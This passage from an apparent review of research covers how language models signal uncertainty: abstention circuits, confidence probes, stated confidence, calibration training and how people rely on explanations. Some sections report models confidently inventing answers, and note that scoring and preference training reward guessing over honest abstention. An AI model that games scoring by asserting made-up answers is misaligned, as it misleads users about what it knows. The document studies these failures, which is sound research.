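The benefit of seeing the full reasoning depended on what readers already knew. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with only the answer and 58.9% with the full reasoning. Among the few who said they knew the answer at once, it was 80.0% with only the answer and 63.6% with the full reasoning. The second comparison is rough because the group was small, but it is consistent with the result for the mathematics students, whom justifications did not help. Explanations seem most useful to people who could not have produced the answer but can follow the steps.

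Readers' sense that they have understood an explanation is a poor guide to whether they have. When participants rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

Following an explanation's steps is seldom enough to judge a factual answer, because the reader also has to know whether the stated facts are true. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied 308 people and found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, though only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

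Evidence helps only if people look at it, and they look less when they have a fluent explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people a model's fact-checks, with the supporting documents one click away. Participants relied on the documents throughout, but less often when they also had a written explanation. They went back to the documents when the explanation seemed thin or flawed, so a mistaken explanation that reads smoothly is the most likely to go unchecked. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people vetted answers faster with retrieved passages than with the full document, and about as well. They were also fast with a model's explanation, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate.

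### When the model says it cannot answer

A refusal makes a limit explicit, but users may not welcome it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mixture of correct answers, invented ones and, for most participants, two or four refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, and they were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

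When the system refused to answer in two of 18 replies, giving a reason raised people's satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. The researchers had assigned the reasons, which were that the system had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information. Neither reason described anything the model had done, so people's greater satisfaction didn't show that the explanation was true.

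Although the cautious system refused some questions, people rated the answers it did give as no more accurate than those of the system that never refused. People who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the system that never refused more highly overall, and were also worse at telling correct answers from invented ones. Nahar and colleagues warn that developers who train models on user preferences may reward guesses over honest refusals.

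## Internal signals of what a model knows, and whether they drive its behaviour

A refusal is useful to a reader only if it depends on something in the model that tracks what the model knows. Researchers have found such signals in several models, and some appear while the model is still processing the question. It is harder to establish whether these signals affect the model's behaviour.

### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

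Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people and found a circuit, active by default, that leads the model to reply that it lacks the information to answer. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for "known entities", meaning people or things whose names the model recognises, and these features suppress that circuit. The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines to answer.

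The researchers confirmed this by activating the known-answer features, or by suppressing those for unknown names or for being unable to answer. The model then stopped declining and stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess, although it knew no more about him than before. This can also happen without intervention. If the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, recognition alone can switch off the refusal, and the model then invents an answer.

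Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four kinds of entity, some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. One known-entity feature responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", while an unknown-entity feature responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown, "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelt name "Michael Joordan".

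Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse to discuss a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it refuse much less often. Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the base model, which was trained only to predict text, but the features also controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing recognition signal to a new behaviour.

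The signal affects recall as well as refusal. Some parts of the network carry facts from a name to the point where the answer will appear, and they draw less on unfamiliar names. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature had the same effect on familiar names. A fact can therefore be stored in the model but be harder to retrieve because the model treats the name as unfamiliar.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew an entity. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and strengthening the features changed this only slightly. The model's answers were a less reliable guide to what it knew than its internal signal.

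### Questions that models answer anyway

Recognising names is not enough to deal with questions about the future, or with questions that leave out necessary information. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how models decide whether to answer such questions. Before writing each word-piece, a model gives every candidate in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. The researchers separated the word-pieces that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure", from all the others, and calculated a margin:

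margin = highest score for starting an answer − highest score for starting to abstain

If the margin is zero or more, the model favours answering. For one unanswerable question, the margin in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B was 3.25, and the model answered. The sign of the margin matched what models then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten fairly small models from five families on three sets of questions, each containing both answerable and unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions had no definite answer in one set, came with passages that lacked the answer in another, and required several steps but had a supporting document missing in the third. The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with a mean AUROC of 0.811. However, the margin still pointed towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from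 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Google's Gemma 3 4B.

The parts of these networks add their outputs together, so the researchers could split the margin into each part's contribution. To find the parts that mattered, they attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. They counted a part as promoting an answer if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. In the median model, only 5.2% of parts fell into either group.

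The parts that promote an answer tend to act earlier. Even on questions where the model eventually abstained, the margin in favour of answering grew through the first 80% of the layers, then fell sharply. On the unanswerable questions that the model went on to answer, the margin kept growing until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to reverse.

When the parts of the models that promote abstention were amplified up to threefold, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions in held-out data, down from 29.6%. But they also refused to answer 41.5% of answerable questions, up from 32.0%. Even amplifying these parts a thousandfold did not eliminate the unsupported answers.

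The account of an early push to answer and a weak late correction is slightly oversimplified, though. When the researchers removed the parts that supposedly promote answering, models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than from answering to abstaining. The AUROC also fell by 0.17 on average, so these parts carry much of the information that distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

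A small separate network given the contributions of the identified parts made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with about 69% for the margin. Most of this improvement came from refusing fewer answerable questions (12.7% instead of 32.0%). These figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions answered fell only from about 30% to about 25%. The models' activations contained useful information that their decisions did not fully reflect.

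These results concern questions that nobody could answer from the information given, so they don't show whether a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge. The signal might even depend partly on the wording of the question. To test this, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) compares probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, with a classifier that uses only word frequencies. If the two did equally well, the probes might be detecting only the choice of words.

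### Whether confidence causes abstention

Even if a probe can read a signal, the model may not use it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four phases with 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. In the first phase, models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, adjusted to match accuracy on other questions, and separately asked the model to rate its confidence.

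In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The researchers modelled this choice with a logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty

Confidence here comes from the first phase, and difficulty is measured by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs. In the curve fitted for GPT-4o, the chance of abstaining falls gradually as confidence rises, from about 73% at 57% confidence to 50% at about 77% and about 27% at 97%. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect on abstaining of difficulty, how easily a search could find relevant information, or the question's topic and wording.

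GPT-4o's abstentions were not very selective. It declined 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7% overall to 69.1% on the questions it answered. On a separate set of calibration questions, its confidence predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.90. At that level, declining the same share of questions by a strict confidence cutoff should have left roughly nine in ten of the remaining answers right. Confidence was the best predictor of abstention in the study, but GPT-4o's abstentions matched it only loosely.

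The third phase used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal activations. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers averaged the activations separately for 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all answered correctly, and took the difference between the averages. They then added this direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, on 500 other questions. The abstention rate was 28.2% without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from shifting confidence between abstaining and the real answers, and about a quarter from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

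This shows that an internal state present before the answer can control abstention, but it's less clear that the state represents confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The direction may therefore partly represent a readiness to abstain, which would change the abstention rate regardless of confidence. Their estimate of two-thirds has the same weakness, because its measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining.

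In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase affected abstention about as much as the threshold did. It also abstained more often than the prompt required. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

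Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models analysed, even after the researchers accounted for confidence based on probabilities. This is surprising because stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Probes on Gemma's activations just before the answer partly predicted both, so each measure seems to reflect part of a richer internal state.

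That internal state only weakly predicted whether Gemma was right. A probe on the same activations separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. Gemma's confidence influenced when it abstained, but Gemma could be confident in a wrong answer.

### How a useful signal can coexist with bad decisions

Confidence can drive abstention even in a model that answers many questions it should decline. The model is most likely to decline the questions it is least confident about, but how many it declines is determined by the threshold, the confidence level below which it abstains. If the threshold is very low, the model will answer almost everything, even if its confidence accurately ranks the questions by how likely it is to get them right.

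*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model judged whether items were valid by answering "yes" or "no". The gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" was generally larger for valid items. But the scores as a whole lay 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the verdict changes, so the model always answered "yes". Moving that point made 81% of the verdicts correct without changing the model's knowledge. This didn't require access to the model's activations, because the output scores already contained the information.

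The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues also depended on prompts that made abstention likely. In the second phase, the researchers warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and advised it to play safe. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B still abstained on only 4% of questions, and they left it out of the analysis. In the fourth phase, Gemma seldom abstained under the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

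Their results therefore show that a model's confidence can guide whether it abstains when the prompt makes abstaining a real option. If a user simply asks a question, the model may answer even when its confidence is low.

### True but vaguer answers

A model that doesn't know a specific fact could give a vaguer answer that is still true, as people often do. The philosopher Paul Grice observed in 1975 that cooperative speakers try to be as informative as the conversation requires while asserting only what they know. Someone unsure which Australian state the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in might say "somewhere in Australia".

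In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) looked for this behaviour in Pythia, a family of models with public training data. They gave the models openings such as "Allan Peiper was born in", then replaced the real names with similar-sounding invented ones. In a sample they checked, the invented names were absent or almost absent from the training text, while the real ones typically appeared hundreds of times.

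In models with more than 2 billion parameters, probes distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9. Other probes could predict, just before the model completed the sentence, whether the completion would be specific or general. The models still gave mostly specific completions, even for invented people, who had no birthplace. Smaller models assigned higher probability to true vague completions, such as "his hometown", than to false specific ones, while larger models did the reverse.

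The models had the information needed for a vaguer answer but did not use it to choose one. However, Pythia models are trained only to continue text, and in most text "was born in" is followed by a named place. Their preference for specific completions is therefore weak evidence about chatbots, which developers also train to admit ignorance. More generally, a model can learn to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones before anyone trains it to act on the difference. Ferrando and colleagues found the same in Gemma 2.

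### Passing questions to a teammate

A model asked what it knows may just repeat what people say about their own knowledge. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this by adapting tests in which animals can skip a trial when they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, the model sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions, then chooses whether to answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate. The aim is for the two of them to get as many right as possible, so a model that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong should pass those on. The game doesn't require the model to report its confidence.

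Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so he could compare each decision with whether the model had been right before. Many of the more recent models tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly, but the relationship was weak. After Ackerman controlled for clues such as a question's topic and length, the correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions, where 1 would be perfect. When he used the model's uncertainty between the answer options instead of its earlier correctness, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. The relationship with correctness is therefore weak partly because the confidence signal doesn't always match correctness.

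The models also relied on misleading clues. Several passed on more of the questions that called for a number, although they had done better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than either member would have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four sets.

Some models had the wrong threshold for delegating. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the game, found that delegating improved the accuracy of eight out of 11 models on science questions but only two on short factual questions. On the factual questions, GPT-4o answered too many itself and Grok 3 delegated too many. However, when the report measured how well each decision matched whether the model had answered correctly earlier, most models showed some self-knowledge on every set of questions.

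Claude Opus 4.1 did poorly in the game. When the prompt did not limit it to a single letter, it gave reasons for its decisions that often contradicted one another, sometimes within the same reply. Ackerman takes this as a sign that no real internal signal was guiding it. The model's decisions are better evidence of whether a signal was guiding it than its explanations are, because a model may follow a signal that it cannot describe, whether or not that counts as introspection in the strong sense that Singh and colleagues require.

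Ackerman's second game tested whether models can anticipate their own answers. A model saw a question it had answered before, without its earlier answer, and a prompt stating that the answer had been wrong. To succeed, it had to work out what it would have answered and choose something else. Several models changed their answers more often than under a neutral prompt, but at best about half as often as they should have. The models that did well at this did not always do well at delegating, so knowing whether one can answer a question may be a different skill from knowing what one would answer.

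### Truth or familiarity

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes that predict hallucinations mainly detect whether a model is recalling something, correctly or not. This challenges the conclusion some researchers have drawn from such probes, that models know when they are wrong. A model that has learned nothing about a woman named Brenda Johnston may invent a birthplace for her, such as Portland. It may also place Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, because his name often appears with that city. Both answers are wrong, but the second uses a real association, much as a correct answer would.

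The researchers had two small models complete 12,293 factual statements. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. They classed the error as associated with the subject if the output changed by more than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B, measured by AUROC.

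| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well and associated ones poorly. Training the model to refuse had the same problem. After it was trained to refuse questions that produced unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused 28% of questions that produced associated errors, almost the same as its 29.5% refusal rate for questions it had answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new ones.

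Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's mistakes overall, but about 29% of its mistakes on the most popular subjects. The errors that these signals miss are therefore a larger share of its mistakes on the topics people are likely to ask about.

This result follows partly from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, because they defined an associated error as one where the model relies heavily on the subject's name, as it does when it is right. They acknowledge this for the attention measurements, and found the same pattern when they disturbed other parts of the computation. The best probe still did better than chance on associated errors, so the activations may contain some information about truth. Both models were small and completed the statements without reasoning first, so it is unclear how far the result applies to current systems.

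The labels used to train a probe also limit what it can show. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) samples six answers to each question and trains a probe to predict whether any of them will be correct. It notes that such labels show whether the model can reach a right answer with that sampling method, not whether it knows the fact or recognises its own mistake.

Comparing repeated answers does not solve the problem either. Cheang and colleagues found that these consistency checks were poor at distinguishing associated errors from correct answers. The checks also miss the repeated misconceptions that Ganesh and colleagues found.

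## Stated confidence, and how explaining first changes it

Most users can't read a model's activations, but they can ask it how sure it is. The reply could reveal a limit of its knowledge that is hard to see in a fluent explanation.

### Three ways to get a confidence score

A model can state its confidence along with its answer. It can also estimate the chance that an answer it has already given is true. Or a user can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

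In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested the review method at Anthropic. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its own "proposed answer" and two options, true and false. They called the probability that the model gave to "true" P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was reasonably well calibrated.

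The models were better at judging whether an answer was correct if they first saw several other answers they had produced. For a question about the third president of the United States, the prompt might list James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington before asking whether Monroe was right. Seeing the other answers helped considerably when answers were short, and less with code and mathematical word problems.

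Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. This ability carried over only partly to other tasks. The same predictor scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on programming and 0.606 on completing stories, and it mostly underestimated the model's chances outside trivia. Training on those tasks as well raised the three scores to 0.987, 0.881 and 0.853.

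Those models were trained almost entirely to predict text. One model looked badly calibrated after further training on human preferences, but flattening its probabilities by the same amount on every test largely fixed this.

### What current models report when asked

In September 2026, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues compared all three methods in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then dropped one because its official answer was disputed. They could not read the models' probabilities, so for P(True) they had each model write a number in a second request. The table shows how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

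| Source of the score | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True) | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Agreement did worst because, like other consistency checks, it misses mistakes that a model repeats. All three extra answers agreed with the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. No right answer can score higher than these errors, so DeepSeek's AUROC could not have exceeded 0.78 even if every right answer had also had unanimous support.

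With so few errors, the exact figures are unreliable. Each of DeepSeek's nine errors accounts for a ninth of its AUROC, so moving one error from the lowest confidence to the highest would lower the score by 0.11. Grading mistakes matter just as much, because a confident right answer marked wrong looks the same as overconfidence. Automatic grading at first marked four right answers from DeepSeek and three from Sonnet as wrong.

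The wording of the request also affected the scores. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the scores in two other ways, such as by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. Scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. A user who checks only answers scored below 80% would check a somewhat different set depending on the wording.

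Agreement may be more useful when the wording of the question also varies. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, found that most of 16 pretrained models were overconfident about facts, and that the best-calibrated scores accounted for inconsistency across rephrased statements. Even the largest of these models did not accurately represent the meaning of phrases that express confidence. Models may need the further training that chatbots receive before their stated confidence can compete with agreement.

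### Waiting for a hedge

Most users never ask a model for a confidence score. They see only the hedges it adds unprompted, such as "I think" or "might", which are much less informative than the scores.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) registered their hypotheses before scoring any responses. They put 142 factual questions to five models with public weights, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and one that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest.

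The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56. Answers without a hedge were wrong 40.2% of the time, compared with about 44% for all answers, so the absence of a hedge was weak evidence that an answer was right.

Much of the difference from the trivia results arises because a hedge can express less than a number. A model that must give a number rates every answer and can rate one at 85% and another at 95%, whereas a hedge is either there or not. At these hedging rates, if we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, about 70% of the time both have a hedge or neither does, which counts as a tie.

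The models also did poorly on the complete questions, hedging 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of right ones (an AUROC of about 0.57), so the incomplete questions do not explain the poor result. The instructions and reasoning settings may have mattered more. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level. A short answer leaves little room to express doubt, and a model that does little reasoning has little chance to find grounds for it. The raters also put words such as "likely" in the same category as plain statements, so some of the answers counted as unhedged contained a weak hedge.

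The questions were harder as well. The models got 39.1% of their answers to the complete questions wrong, compared with 8% or 9% in the trivia comparison, and many of the questions targeted common misconceptions. Neither study tried both methods on the same models and questions, so the results don't show how much each of these differences contributed.

A model's expressions of uncertainty can be more informative when the prompt asks for them. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 a list of such expressions to use in their answers, then converted them to numbers using a table of how people interpret 115 expressions. The resulting scores beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, but were worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics. Part of the problem is that models use the expressions differently from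 people. For example, "possible" often went with much less uncertainty than a human reader would assume. Scores improved when the researchers used how often each model had been right when it used a given expression.

### Slow thinking

If a model works through a question before it states its confidence, the reasoning might expose weaknesses in its answer, or it might raise the model's confidence without good reason. Two studies from 2025 seem to support opposite conclusions.

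*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. It compared each with an ordinary model built on the same base, using two sets of factual questions and four sets of harder multiple-choice questions. All the models had about 32 billion parameters. Each had to reason step by step, assess its confidence and then choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration and ranking.

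This count may overstate the evidence slightly, because the results list identical scores for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, on all six datasets, which looks like a copying error. But the pattern doesn't depend on those two models, and it isn't just a by-product of better answers. On one factual dataset, for example, GLM-Z1 answered fewer questions correctly than its ordinary counterpart (57% compared with 64%), yet its calibration error was lower (0.209 compared with 0.246) and its AUROC was higher (0.721 compared with 0.643).

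The ordinary models also explained their answers before stating their confidence, so explanation alone cannot account for the difference. Yoon and colleagues attribute it to "slow thinking", which includes considering alternatives, checking and backtracking. When they cut the reasoning off at successive points and asked for a confidence level each time, the reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned further. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on one dataset they were best calibrated before they had written any reasoning.

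One chain of thought concerned a question whose answer was the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes. The model's answer never changed, but its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out.

To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, the researchers edited the chains of thought of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked it again for its answer and confidence. The table gives the results on the two factual datasets.

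| Reasoning the model saw | TriviaQA calibration error | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA calibration error | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without words such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
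| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Reasoning without alternatives and backtracking is close to an ordinary justification, since it keeps only the steps that support the final answer. It helped the model rank its answers but left it about as overconfident as it was with no reasoning. The model's explicit assessment of its confidence made little difference. This suggests that a model gains much more from looking for reasons it might be wrong than from explaining why it is right.

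Slow thinking also helped ordinary models. Adding three examples of it to the prompt cut GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029 and raised its AUROC from 0.631 to 0.796.

### Deeper reasoning and wrong answers

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic, concluding in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply. They tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high levels of reasoning on five datasets, which included school science, postgraduate science and obscure facts. On questions that a model got wrong at every level, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between the low and high levels.

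When every answer in a group is wrong, accuracy is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. The result means that the models became more confident in answers that stayed wrong. It excludes questions that deeper reasoning helped them get right. Suppose deeper reasoning raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 75% and its average confidence from 80% to 85%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 10, even if the model also becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes.

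Something like this happened on the postgraduate science questions, where going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered the calibration error by 5.5. Averaged over all five datasets, deeper reasoning also improved accuracy and calibration.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared models that think slowly with models that don't, whereas Mei and colleagues let models that already think slowly think for longer. Yoon and colleagues also tried extending a model's thinking by adding "Wait" to the end of its chain of thought, but this did not reliably improve calibration. The studies therefore agree that some slow thinking helps but more may not.

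The results still conflict on questions of fact. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, deeper reasoning raised accuracy a little but raised calibration error more. On Yoon and colleagues' two factual datasets, slow thinking improved calibration but did little for accuracy. Those questions were easier, and the models answered 45% to 82% of them correctly. When a model thinks longer about a subject it knows something about, it may recall a plausible alternative to its answer, but if it knows almost nothing, it may only find more support for its first guess. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

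A second experiment by Mei and colleagues partly fits this. They gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to state its confidence in the original answer. Average calibration became slightly worse when the instructions were neutral but improved when they told the copy to look for flaws, most clearly on SimpleQA. Human readers likewise accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. But the improvement in calibration came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident after reviewing its reasoning, and the researchers could not establish why.

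### Fine-tuning on explanations

Developers can also build explanation into training. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Llama 2 7B on 18 tasks, once with answers alone and once with written reasoning, or a rationale, before each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. Training with rationales lowered accuracy on 11 tasks but raised it by more than 40 percentage points on the mathematical tasks.

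Training on answers alone usually damages calibration, and training with rationales reduced the damage on 12 tasks. On the five where rationales helped most, the average calibration error was 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training with rationales. The untrained model's error was 0.122 without rationales and 0.105 with them.

Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence, so these figures measure agreement among answers. Gains in accuracy and gains in calibration had a correlation of 0.97. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, but some of it may follow from how calibration error is calculated. If a model gives the same answer nearly every time, its confidence is close to 100% and its calibration error is roughly its error rate, so anything that makes it more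 accurate also makes it look better calibrated.

### Training confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model's stated confidence directly. The model states its confidence before it starts reasoning and again after it has answered. The first number should be the chance that the model will solve the problem, and the second the chance that the answer it gave is right.

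During training, the model attempts each problem several times. If it succeeds in three attempts out of four, the target for the first number is 0.75 every time. The target for the second is 1 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one. The model earns a reward for each number, along with rewards for correct answers and for following the format:

reward for confidence = 1 − (stated confidence − target)²

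Because of the squared error, exaggerating its confidence would not increase the model's average reward. If answers of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, stating a confidence of 0.7 earns the highest average reward.

The table compares two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model, one trained with CALIBER and the other trained only to give correct answers. Both versions learned from mathematics problems, so the other three datasets show whether the skill carries over. CALIBER's scores are for the second number.

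| Dataset | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, CALIBER | Calibration error, answers only | Calibration error, CALIBER | AUROC, answers only | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83.3% | 81.7% | 0.162 | 0.022 | 0.528 | 0.797 |
| Postgraduate science (GPQA) | 59.9% | 58.0% | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.503 | 0.731 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 57.4% | 57.0% | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.509 | 0.857 |
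| Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | 5.1% | 4.9% | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.506 | 0.673 |

On trivia, the two versions answered almost the same share of questions correctly. One version's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, but the other's did no better than guessing. A model's failure to signal its limits can therefore result from how developers trained it, and is weak evidence of how much it knows.

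Most of this improvement comes from rewarding calibration in any form. Several simpler methods that train a single confidence score ranked answers about as well as CALIBER, and one ranked them slightly better on all three datasets outside mathematics. CALIBER's advantage was mainly lower calibration error. Matching each number to its own target seems to matter, since swapping the two targets increased calibration error on the same three datasets.

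Reasoning changed the model's confidence in the right direction, but not by much. In the 7-billion-parameter version, confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points after reasoning when the answer was right, and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

This kind of training can stall if a model always states nearly the same confidence, because the rewards then have little variation to reinforce. Finlay and colleagues therefore train the first number alone for a while before adding the other goals. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same problem and proposes training on supervised examples with a wider range of confidence before reinforcement learning.

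*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests why such training can work without teaching the model new facts. It reports that the pretrained model already contains a signal of uncertainty, and that training improves how the model puts this signal into words. After training, the model stated low confidence in most of its wrong answers.

Stated confidence is still much too high on questions where the model knows very little. With CALIBER, the larger model answered about 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, yet its calibration error implies an average stated confidence of around 45%. One of the simpler methods had a slightly lower calibration error on these questions (0.374), but it was worse at ranking the answers.

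## When models abstain, and how well they explain why

A model can give an answer even when its confidence is low. Most tests and much of training favor guessing over abstaining because they score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that tests encourage models to make things up when they give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 100 questions where its best guess has a 30% chance of being right, a model would score about 30 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Guessing would still raise its expected score if the chance were only 1%.

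They suggest telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. If p is the chance of being right, then:

expected score for answering = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

Abstaining still scores 0, so answering pays only if p is above 0.75. The 100 guesses would now earn 30 points and lose 210.

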